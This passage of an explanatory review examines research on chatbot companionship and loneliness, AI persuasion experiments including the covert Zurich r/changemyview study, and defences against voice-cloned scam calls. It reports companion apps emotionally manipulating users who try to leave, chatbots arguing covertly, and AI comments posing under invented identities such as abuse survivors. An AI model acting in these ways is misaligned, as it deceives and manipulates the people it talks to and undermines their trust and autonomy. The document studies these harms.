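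In each row of Zhang and colleagues' table, reduced time with people accounts for only about 30% of the total association between engagement and lower well-being, which does not support their conclusion that it mainly explains the link. The direct links that make up the rest of the association are not statistically significant, but a nonsignificant link can still be larger than a significant one. When the researchers left out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, the direct links for intensity and self-disclosure became significant. Something other than lost time with people may therefore explain much of the association.

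The study also can't establish cause and effect, mainly because the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, which also measured well-being and current chatbot use. They asked a single question about the past week. A user who became depressed in the months before that survey might have stopped seeing friends, talked to a chatbot more and reported low well-being. His answers would fit the displacement chain even though the depression came first. The researchers adjusted for well-being a year earlier, but that would not capture a depression that began since then. They also couldn't check whether heavy users had been spending less time with people all along.

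The findings are also less certain because only 37% of the original participants returned. Most of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. But heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. If many happy heavy users dropped out, heavy use would look worse among the remaining participants than it really was. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this, but they acknowledge that it can't remove bias from differences they didn't measure.

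### Which comes first, the chatbot or the loneliness

Repeated surveys can better separate the effect of AI companionship on loneliness from the effect of loneliness on seeking AI companionship. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries every three months for a year. Their results depended on how they measured loneliness.

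On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated later, and people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more later. Folk told 404 Media that the two effects were small and of similar size. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

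The evidence therefore better supports loneliness leading to chatbot use than the reverse. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, Folk and Dunn suggest that easy but shallow exchanges with AI may replace more rewarding ones with people. Their results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. They call their analyses exploratory, and Folk cautioned against describing the pattern as a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could drive both chatbot use and loneliness.

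The two measures may disagree because chatbots affect some parts of loneliness and not others. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. People with closer bonds felt more strongly that the AI met their need for care and belonging, but loneliness differed only weakly between the groups. Someone can evidently feel cared for by a chatbot and still be about as lonely as someone who treats it as a tool. This was a single survey, so it does not show how either person would feel without the chatbot.

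### Already having friends

Heavy chatbot use might be less risky for people who have close relationships, and chatbots might protect people who have none. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI to test both ideas.

People with fewer close ties were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, which is consistent with compensation. About 12% of all users gave companionship as their main purpose, and the share rose by about three percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in social network size. People with fewer ties also disclosed more to the chatbots.

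Having more friends was associated with greater well-being to a similar degree whether or not people used chatbots mainly for companionship. Each standard deviation increase in network size was associated with 0.56 points more well-being on a seven-point scale among companionship users, and 0.49 points more among users with other main purposes. The difference of 0.07 was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.28). If chatbots made up for a lack of friends, the association should be weaker among companionship users, so this result counts against that explanation. It doesn't rule out a modest effect, because at the lower end of the interval the figure for companionship users would be 0.35.

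The survey's other main finding was that having more friends went with higher well-being among all users, but less strongly among those who used chatbots heavily, whatever the purpose. The table shows how many points above or below the average well-being score four kinds of user would be, calculated from the survey's coefficients. "Few" and "light" mean one standard deviation below average, and "many" and "heavy" mean one above.

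| | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Few close ties | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| Many close ties | +0.37 | +0.65 |
| Gap between many and few | 1.24 | 0.80 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits that people get from their friends, but the table also allows a more favourable reading. The gap between people with many ties and people with few is narrower among heavy users because heavy users with few ties do much better than light users with few ties, as we would expect if chatbots compensate for a lack of ties. Heavy users with many ties do best. Since this is a single survey, it is also possible that contented people use the platform more. Part of the intensity scale measures whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots, and cheerful people may be more likely to say they are.

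People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on well-being than others who used them equally intensively. Heavier use was associated with higher well-being among other users, but this association almost disappeared among companionship users. Why people use chatbots therefore seems to matter at least as much as how long they spend with them.

Other evidence is more favourable to the idea that chatbots can compensate for a lack of human relationships. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) cites a large study of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions had higher well-being, and the association was strongest among the loneliest. Perhaps companion chatbots help very lonely people more than they help the average Character.AI user, or the two groups use them differently. Neither study randomly assigned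 lonely people to use a chatbot, so neither can show which explanation is right.

All these findings compare people who already had friends with people who lacked them. They support the familiar conclusion that people with more close relationships tend to be happier, and suggest that this is also true of chatbot users. They do not show that making a friend would change a lonely user's outcomes from those in the top row of the table to those in the bottom row. Li's trial comes closer to testing this, but its students were mostly mildly lonely at the start and may already have had other friends.

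### Whether friends reduce dependence on a chatbot

Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence separately from loneliness, by asking people how distressed they felt when away from the chatbot and how much they needed it. Most people scored low, and the average after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Dependence (coefficient 0.10) rose with daily use more clearly than loneliness did, but here too people chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused the increase.

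People who start using a companion chatbot at researchers' request seldom become attached enough to continue. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing. Guingrich and Graziano also cite a five-week experiment in which people who used chatbots for emotional and social conversation grew more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them, and came to like spending time with other people more. These results are reassuring about casual users, but they are weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion chatbot themselves, who are probably the ones most at risk.

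The observational evidence is consistent with power-dependence theory, which predicts that people depend less on chatbots when they have human alternatives. Folk and Dunn's participants used chatbots more after they began to feel less connected, and in the 2025 Character.AI survey, people with small social networks were slightly more likely to use chatbots for companionship.

No experiment described here tested whether gaining a friend makes someone rely less on a chatbot. Li's trial comes close, since its chat rooms stayed open for another week after it ended. According to Hepburn, 33% of the students with a human partner kept talking, compared with 14% of those with the chatbot Sam, and 3% of the journal group kept writing. Because each student had only one of these options, the trial shows that a peer held students' interest better than a chatbot did, but not whether a peer would draw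 someone away from a chatbot they already used.

One reason to expect friends to help only partly is that their company has to meet the same need the chatbot was meeting, and that need may have little to do with how lonely a person generally is. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who wanted company or support on the first day were more likely to see Replika as humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), but general loneliness was almost unrelated to how humanlike they found it (0.03). Those who saw it as more humanlike also reported that it affected their relationships more, usually for the better.

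The other reason is that some users may feel responsible for the chatbot. De Freitas argues that companion apps appeal to people's wish to give care as well as receive it, and cites an audit in which all five major platforms examined used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. In one message, the companion said it existed only for the user. Li attributed the success of human partners to people's need to give support, and an app that seems to suffer when its user leaves could exploit the same need. A user who spends the evening with a friend may still feel guilty about leaving the chatbot alone.

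## Does discussion with other people weaken AI persuasion?

People with many friends can still be persuaded by a chatbot. Suppose a commuter supports a planned congestion charge in his city, and a chatbot argues against it for 15 minutes. That evening he tells his sister about the conversation. She can help by making it more likely that he ends up with a view he has good reasons for, rather than just defending his old opinion, since the chatbot may be right. How hard this is depends partly on how much the chatbot has already changed his view.

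### How strongly AI systems persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

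In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine. The table shows how much further each group of human persuaders moved opinion than a non-political chat did.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
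|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and were asked to donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

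The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In all these conversations, the AI argued openly for a position. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared open argument with covert argument. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks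 of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, which may explain much of the difference. The result is therefore weaker evidence about companion chatbots, whose users may talk for hours about the relationships and decisions that a manipulative system would try to influence.

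Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Campaign figures suggest that few people choose to have one. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one American political firm sent over 3 million texts before the 2026 midterm elections that led to about 35,000 conversations. Even if every conversation had moved a voter by 21 points, the average shift per text would have been about a quarter of a point.

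### What a friend could notice

The commuter can tell his sister that a chatbot argued with him about the congestion charge because he knows that it did. If it had covertly tried to persuade him for eight weeks, he could not have told her. She would have been unlikely to notice a change in his view, because a one-point shift means that, on balance, about one person in a hundred switches sides, and people change their minds for many other reasons.

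Friends are therefore better able to respond to open persuasion than to covert persuasion, and open persuasion also had a much larger effect in this trial. A covert shift of one point could still decide a close election, but detecting it would take measurements on thousands of users.

Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade you may not weaken its effect, however. In the experiment reported in *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. The researchers told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, and the warning did not detectably weaken the effect. Labels seem no more protective. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports that, among 1,601 Americans, AI-written policy arguments were about as persuasive with a label as without one. In the conspiracy experiment, participants had good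 reason to be persuaded, because the AI relied on evidence. A warning might do more against bad arguments, but the sister should not expect much from telling her brother that the chatbot was trying to change his mind.

His impression of the chatbot's honesty would not help her much either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a conversation partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive. To find out whether the chatbot misled him, she would have to check its claims against another source. Checking 37 claims over dinner would be impractical, but she could ask him which one changed his mind and look that one up.

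### The r/changemyview experiment

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong persuasive effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world. An experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview is a partial exception, because its subjects were ordinary forum members who did not know anyone was studying them. It also shows how a community with a clear rule against undisclosed AI responded when somebody broke it.

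The forum has almost 4 million users. Members post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply makes them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated comments in these debates. The Decoder reported a total of 1,783. The researchers later disclosed 34 accounts.

*Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract and the researchers' only write-up, describes how the system worked. The system selected posts it could answer without knowing about events after 2023 and assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third condition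 used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, an AI judge picked the best, and a researcher reviewed it for harmful content before it appeared.

Many of the comments relied on made-up personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission, and found that 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity. Because these comments deceived readers about who was speaking, they were manipulation as defined earlier, even where their arguments were sound.

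The AI comments won deltas far more often than human ones did:

| Type of comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% |
| AI, trained on past winners | 9.0% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% |

The personalised and generic rates are too close for the experiment to show that personal information helped.

The comparison with humans is less secure than the numbers make it look. Willison (2025) reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the planned instructions allowed the AI to make up a persona and past experiences. Honest commenters could draw only on their own, so the result may partly reflect fabrication, which could make a human writer more persuasive too. The researchers also posted only the best of 16 drafts.

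The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 to 478. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the AI's average success rate in the remaining sample was around 15%. If none of the excluded posts had produced a delta, the rate across all posts would have been about 7%, still more than twice the human baseline. The AI probably had an advantage on this forum, but its size is uncertain. A delta also records only what someone says during a debate they asked for, and nobody followed up with the posters to see whether they kept their new opinions.

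### What the forum's rule did and did not achieve

The ban did not keep the comments out, and according to the extended abstract, no user ever raised the concern that AI had written them. Some members may still have been suspicious. In their announcement about the experiment, which AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, the moderators reassured members that the forum's Rule 3, which protects civil debate, did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts there. The rule may normally have made members hesitate to call someone a bot in public, which would have made the ban harder to enforce.

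Reddit's enforcement caught more accounts than the members did. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that the company removed 21 of the 34 accounts, although it notes some confusion about the order of events. The moderators listed the other 13 as still active when they made their announcement. Reddit could remove an account for breaking the site's terms without knowing what it was for, and the company has said that it did not know about the project in advance.

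The moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them after it had ended. The moderators waited for the university to answer their ethics complaint before telling members on 26 April. For four months, posters therefore had no reason to treat these commenters differently from anyone else. Someone running a real influence campaign would presumably never have told the moderators.

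Once the moderators knew, the community achieved a good deal. The moderators published the names of the active accounts and left the comments up so members could reread them in context. They also asked the university to apologise and to keep the results unpublished. The university's ethics commission had given the lead researcher a formal warning, and it promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. At first it defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised, gave up publication and stopped using the data. By then Reddit was also threatening legal action, so the members' anger may not have been decisive.

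These sanctions worked on university researchers, who had careers and reputations to lose. An anonymous propagandist could open new accounts the next day, and would be more like Frank Ellis, the Shasta County rancher who did not care what his neighbours thought.

Exposing the experiment also did harm. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asks whether members will still trust that they are not talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. People who suspect every stranger of being a bot also lose the benefit of strangers' honest objections.

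Discussion may still offer protection despite this case. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the poster's view, so most of the humans in a thread were arguing the same side as the AI. Other members could defend the original view further down the thread, but the researchers did not report whether AI comments won fewer deltas when someone rebutted them. The commuter's sister, by contrast, can take either side and knows that her brother has been talking to a chatbot.

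### Whether talking it over would help

None of the experiments above randomly assigned people to discuss an AI's arguments with a friend or a group before giving their final opinion. They can't show directly how much talking to his sister helps the commuter, but they give some idea of the persuasion she would have to counter.

If she argues for the charge, her influence may be weaker than the chatbot's. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, while AI moved it by about 13. If opposing influences simply cancelled out, someone as persuasive as those people would undo a little over a third of the chatbot's effect. This estimate is rough, because the second argument a person hears may count for more or less than the first. The persuaders in those experiments were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI may not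 have the same advantage over people the listener knows and trusts, and they cite research in which relationships made texts between friends unusually effective.

Trust can also spread the chatbot's influence to other people. Suppose four friends each rate their support for the charge at 70 out of 100, and a chatbot moves one of them down to 57. They then talk until everyone settles on the group's average, 66.75. The friend who used the chatbot moves back up 9.75 points, but the other three each move 3.25 points towards the chatbot's position, so the group's combined shift is still 13 points. If the same chatbot had moved all four friends to 57, the discussion would have left them there.

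This arithmetic assumes that people only average their opinions. Real discussions can do better when someone contributes new information, such as traffic figures from a city that already has a charge. The chatbot's case may also become less persuasive when people repeat it to others. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that a conversation with an AI model was 41–52% more persuasive than a static message from the same model. Someone summarising the chatbot's points at dinner can't answer every objection as fluently as the chatbot did, so the other friends may be harder to persuade than he was.

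Group pressure is a less reliable remedy than new information. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on human groups that separates what people say in public from what they accept in private. Majorities mostly produce public agreement, as in Asch's experiments with lines, while minorities change private judgments more than public behaviour. If the commuter's whole family tells him that he is wrong, he may agree to keep the peace but still believe what the chatbot told him. If he keeps arguing for the chatbot's opinion over several weeks, he may persuade some of them without their admitting it. Most of this research is decades old and none of it was about chatbots, but it gives families a reason to ask what someone still finds convincing and not to treat his silence as agreement. The paper's own experiment tested AI agents, so it is not evidence about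 people. The agents gave one another little protection from a false claim, and groups of ten were not significantly more robust than a lone agent.

The effect of even a successful conversation with his sister may wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again months later, the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, while a small effect of the AI remained. The sister's influence might last longer because she will see her brother again and can return to the subject. But the chatbot is also available every day, and if he keeps consulting it about the charge, one good conversation at dinner is unlikely to be enough.

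## Do code words and trusted contacts stop AI-assisted scams?

Someone who gets an emergency call in a relative's cloned voice needs only to find out who is calling. They could do that in seconds by asking for a *code word*, a secret word that relatives or colleagues agree on in advance to prove who they are, or by hanging up and dialling the relative's usual number. Security organisations recommend both, but the evidence for them consists mostly of individual cases and surveys. No trial appears to have measured how many scams a code word stops.

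### How a cloned-voice emergency call works

Suppose a retired teacher answers the phone and hears her grandson crying. He says the police have arrested him after a crash, he needs $9,000 for bail within the hour, and she mustn't tell his parents. The scam relies on her trust in his voice, on urgency and on secrecy.

Scammers can now clone a voice from about ten seconds of audio and use it to hold a conversation in real time, according to NCSC's *Week 31* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's national cybersecurity centre. The teacher can't rely on her ear to detect a cloned voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time and mistook a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to scam scripts,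 including a fake bank call with an "uh" and an "um", and did no better than chance at telling which voices were human.

Amit Gupta of the security firm Pindrop told AFP, in The Straits Times' *‘20 minutes of terror’*, that a cloned voice in distress may only need to sound believable for a few seconds. Scammers aim to make the victim act before verifying anything, and they often add other voices, such as a lawyer or a court clerk, to keep up the pressure.

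Secrecy keeps the teacher from getting a second opinion. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) describes scripts in which fraudsters tell their targets to speak to nobody and coach them on how to answer a suspicious bank teller.

It is hard to say how often these calls succeed. The FBI put American losses to AI-enabled scams at over $893 million in 2025, but only part of that involved voice cloning. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* reports on an experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 4,100 American adults. Up to 36.1% said they would comply with an AI-powered "relative in distress" call or were unsure whether they would. That figure measures what people expect they would do. The researchers also found that a call's persuasiveness mattered more than how human the voice sounded, which fits Gupta's point.

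### What a code word and a call back each check

A voice clone copies the grandson's voice but not what he knows, so the teacher can ask the caller for a code word and ignore how the caller sounds.

A grandmother can also check whether the caller has her grandson's phone by hanging up and dialing the number she has saved. Scammers can make his number appear on her screen, but faking a number doesn't redirect calls made to it, so her real grandson's phone will ring. Hanging up also interrupts the pressure for a minute or two.

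Most of the well-known cases ended through contact with the real relative, including the following three, in which the families did not use a code word. CyberGuy's *AI voice scams can clone your family’s voice* describes the Trapps, a Californian family whose "son" said he had injured a pregnant woman in a car accident. A courier was already on the way to collect $15,000 when they grew suspicious and phoned their real son. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, had reached his bank when his son rang to tell him it was a scam. Liz Benz, a mother in Buffalo, believed for 20 minutes that a gunman was holding her son, until he sent a selfie from a football game.

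In 2024, a Ferrari executive improvised something close to a code word. He doubted a caller who claimed to be the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and asked which book Vigna had recently recommended to him. The caller couldn't answer. The question worked without any prior agreement, but the executive, unlike Benz, was already suspicious.

These cases probably give too favourable a picture. Benz told AFP that many victims who contacted her wanted to stay anonymous out of shame, so families who lost money may be less likely to appear in the news.

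The two checks fail in different situations, so a family does better with both:

| Situation | Code word | Call back to a saved number |
|---|---|---|
| The family never prepared | No protection | Still works |
| The scammer fakes the relative's number | Still works | Still works |
| Someone has revealed the word | No protection | Still works |
| The real relative doesn't pick up | Still works | Settles nothing |
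| The scammer has taken over the relative's messaging account | Works unless the word is in old messages | Fails if the call goes through that account |
| The person who answers panics and checks nothing | No protection | No protection |

Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) warns that a scammer who has hijacked an account can answer calls made through it. An ordinary telephone call avoids this problem.

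### How a code word fails

Code words most often fail because families never agree on one. In a survey reported in CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026), 74% of Australians agreed that they should set up a safe word with their loved ones, but only 20% had done so. Insurance Business' *Australians say they can spot AI scams, tests suggest otherwise* adds that 67% had not discussed AI-generated scams with relatives or friends.

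A code word only helps if the person receiving the call asks for it. Jennifer DeStefano, who later testified to a US Senate subcommittee, received a ransom call in what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter's voice. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* quotes her asking how often anyone has stopped a loved one in despair to validate their identity, and answering that this has almost certainly never happened. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports a similar point from a marketing professor, who says that a familiar voice lowers people's defences. The professor still recommends a safe word, though people would have to ask for it while their defences are down.

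People also forget the code word because they hardly ever use it. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies audio deepfakes, has one with his wife and suggests that couples quiz each other now and then. He likes code words because they are simple and hard to get around, provided the person receiving the call thinks clearly enough to ask for the word.

Others give the word away or choose one that a stranger could guess. When one Scientific American editor proposed a question that only her family could answer, a relative typed the answer into the group chat, and they had to start again. Another editor's partner rejected every suggestion by imagining how hostage-takers might say the word by chance. On its StaySafeOnline website, the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, advises families to avoid birthdays and pet names, share the word in person or over an encrypted channel,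 and change it if anyone posts a hint online.

Finally, the caller may make an excuse for not giving the code word. The false grandson can sob that he can't think, then hand over to a "lawyer" who has never heard of it. The teacher therefore also needs a rule that she sends no money without the word, whoever is speaking. But a real grandson with concussion might forget the word too, so if the caller can't give it, she should hang up and ring her grandson's usual number.

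Suppose 100 grandparents get such a call and all of them believe the voice. Twenty have a code word, the same share as in the Australian survey. Half of those remember to ask for it, and one of these ten accepts an excuse for not giving it. Code words then stop nine of the 100 scams. If nobody accepted an excuse, they would stop only one more. If all 20 asked, the number would rise from nine to 18, and if all 100 families had a word but still only half asked, it would rise to 45. On these assumptions, families gain much more from agreeing on a word and practising it than from finding a perfect one. StaySafeOnline advises people to test their safe word regularly.

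### Whether anyone has tested code words

The closest study is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), listed by the German cybersecurity research centre CISPA. The researchers staged the scam with 14 people, in seven pairs of relatives or friends. Participants volunteered their voices for cloning, and the other person in the pair received a call in the cloned voice from a number they trusted. The researchers then analysed how people experienced and responded to the call.

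They found the combination highly persuasive in getting people to go along with the request. Participants thought it would work best in family emergencies, such as an arrest or a car accident. This was a qualitative study of only seven pairs, so it can't establish a success rate among the public.

The only immediate defence participants saw was for families and friends to agree on code words that scammers could not easily work out. The researchers repeated this suggestion and called for tools to help people detect such scams. Although the study tested the scam, it did not test whether code words would stop it.

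Later work shows that some families adopt code words, but it doesn't show whether the words help. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people in the United States, one participant described a neighbour who lost $15,000 to a fake family emergency call. The participant's own family then set up code words without any official guidance. A spoken check may matter especially to people like her, because a selfie like the one that reassured Benz is no use to someone who can't see it.

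Some evidence supports verification in general. CommBank's *Why scams still succeed* describes a national survey and behavioural experiment with 3,157 Australians in January 2026. When people had avoided a scam, they most often said it was because they spotted red flags, remembered advice or took steps to verify the request. These are their own explanations, and they cover scams of every kind.

### Isolation and having nobody to ask

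Many scams don't impersonate a relative whom the target could call back, so the target needs someone to consult. DeLiema and colleagues' 2019 report has the most detailed evidence on this, though it dates from before voice cloning was common. They surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Of these, 47% had not engaged with the fraudster, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money.

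Only 11% of those contacted by telephone lost money, compared with 53% of those who met the scam on social media. The telephone figure may not apply to calls from someone posing as a grandson in distress, because the common telephone scams in the survey were calls from people posing as tax officials and technicians.

People who lost money were lonelier on average than the others, scoring 4.5 compared with 4.0 on a scale from 3 to 9. They were also more likely to be widowed or divorced. Among those who engaged with the offer, people were more likely to lose money if they had nobody to discuss it with or chose not to discuss it. One respondent did ask their children, who were fairly certain that the offer was a fraud.

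This fits the idea that other people protect targets but doesn't prove it. The survey came after the scams, so the loss may have caused some of the loneliness. People who already had doubts may also have been more likely to ask someone, so the doubts could have saved them rather than the conversation. The sample is also unusual, because fewer than 2% of the more than 90,000 people invited took part. All of them had reported a scam, which the most ashamed victims may never do.

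Friends may help most before a scam begins. Among respondents who had heard of the particular scam before, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of those who had not. More than 40% said they had learned about scams by word of mouth, although few considered it a good source.

A follow-up study, *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025), has not settled the question of isolation. It focused on people's beliefs about the world and surveyed 3,087 American adults, 19% of whom reported losing money to a scam in the previous year. One hypothesis was that people who see asking others for advice as a sign of weakness would be easier to defraud. A pilot study found no such link, but it measured this belief with a questionnaire about self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to cope), and confident people may still be willing to ask for advice.

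Australian research suggests that many victims have someone to ask but don't. In CommBank's *A simple conversation could help stop a scam, new CBA research says* (2026), 34% of the victims who never spoke to anyone gave embarrassment as a reason, 33% thought it unnecessary and 31% thought they could handle it themselves. Yet 84% of those surveyed thought it worthwhile to talk to a loved one about scams. Gerri Walsh, president of the foundation that funded the 2019 survey, says in FINRA's *These Behaviors Make You a Scam Target* that isolation could also be voluntary, because some victims did not want to be told the offer was a fraud.

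CommBank's *Spotting a scam is only half the battle, new research reveals* reports that only 4.7% of victims aged 65 and over spoke to someone before they realised it was a scam. This could mean that hardly anyone talks to someone in time, or that talking works and the people it protects never become victims. Suppose 1,000 people encounter a scam and half of them talk to someone. If 2% of those who talk and 40% of those who don't lose money, 10 of the 210 victims, or 4.8%, will have talked. The percentage would be the same if only 48 of the 1,000 talked and it made no difference. Researchers need to survey people who escaped the scam as well as victims to tell which explanation is right.

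### Bank staff and nominated contacts

A fraudster can tell the teacher not to ring her family, but she may still have to deal with a cashier to withdraw $9,000. In the 2019 survey, 20% of those who engaged with a scam said an organisation, often a bank or a money transfer service, had intervened or tried to. Of those people, 51% avoided losing money.

The number alone doesn't show a benefit, though DeLiema and colleagues call it promising. About 57% of everyone who engaged avoided a loss, so people who met with an intervention did slightly worse than average. The likely reason is that staff usually step in when a customer is about to pay, after most people who would have backed out unaided have already done so. If nearly all the rest would otherwise have paid, stopping half of them is a large effect, but the survey had no comparison group to show what they would have done.

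AARP, the American organisation for older people, runs a course called BankSafe for bank and credit union staff. Researchers at Virginia Tech compared employees who had taken it with others who had not. Trained staff reported about four times as many suspected cases of exploitation and saved about 16 times as much money. The savings figure is less reliable than it sounds, because one or two large withdrawals can dominate the total. The result still suggests that trained staff can protect customers whose relatives know nothing about a scam call.

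To help involve relatives, American brokerage firms have had to ask customers since 2018 to name a *trusted contact* whom the firm may telephone if it suspects exploitation. The contact gains no power over the account. Because the firm makes the call, it can reach the contact even if a fraudster has told the customer to keep the payment secret. The firm can also put a temporary hold on a suspicious payment by an older customer, which gives everyone time to talk.

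Customers can decline to name a trusted contact, and those with nobody to consult, who seem to be at higher risk, may have nobody to name. The contact could also be a relative who is exploiting the customer. How trusted contacts are meant to work is much clearer than how much money they save.

### When the community brings the fraud in

*Affinity fraud* is fraud that spreads through trust within a group, such as a congregation or an immigrant community. The fraudster belongs to the group or pretends to, and often wins over a respected member first. Other members then invest because they trust that person, who may not know it is a fraud.

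Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which collapsed in 2008, spread partly in this way through Jewish charities and social circles in the United States. Madoff was treasurer of the board at Yeshiva University in New York. Another trustee chaired the university's investment committee and ran a fund that had placed nearly all its money with Madoff. The university had invested in that fund. These investors had plenty of people to consult, but many of those people trusted Madoff too.

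Affinity fraud doesn't contradict the survey finding that isolated people lose money more often. Less than 2% of the respondents had reported investment fraud, and a target's friends have no reason to recommend a telephone tax scam. Whether close ties protect someone probably depends on the kind of scam and on what friends do when someone asks them.

Some friends vouch for an offer instead of checking it. Suppose a member of a choir offers the others an investment that pays 2% a month. One woman in the choir asks a friend about it, and he truthfully says that he has known the man for years and has received every payment. But a Ponzi scheme also pays its early investors, using money from later ones. The friend's experience would be the same whether the investment was sound or fraudulent, so it should hardly reassure her.

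A friend can check an offer against sources the fraudster doesn't control, such as the financial regulator's register or an accountant who doesn't know anyone involved. CommBank's *Aussies are learning what could help protect them from scams* suggests doing this on a small scale, by going through online marketplace listings with a trusted friend before buying.

Checking is harder in a close-knit group, because a request for audited accounts can sound like an accusation. The choir could then punish the alto for rudeness with the same informal sanctions that enforced norms among Shasta County's ranchers, which would help the fraudster. If the choir had a standing rule that an outsider reviews every investment offered within it, she wouldn't have to single anyone out.

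Trust in a relative can make a scam more convincing, but the relative can also help expose it. When the retired teacher hears what sounds like her grandson introducing a lawyer, she has a reason to trust a stranger. If she hangs up and calls her grandson at home, he can tell her that he never called.

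## Do support groups help people caught in delusional or dependent chatbot use?

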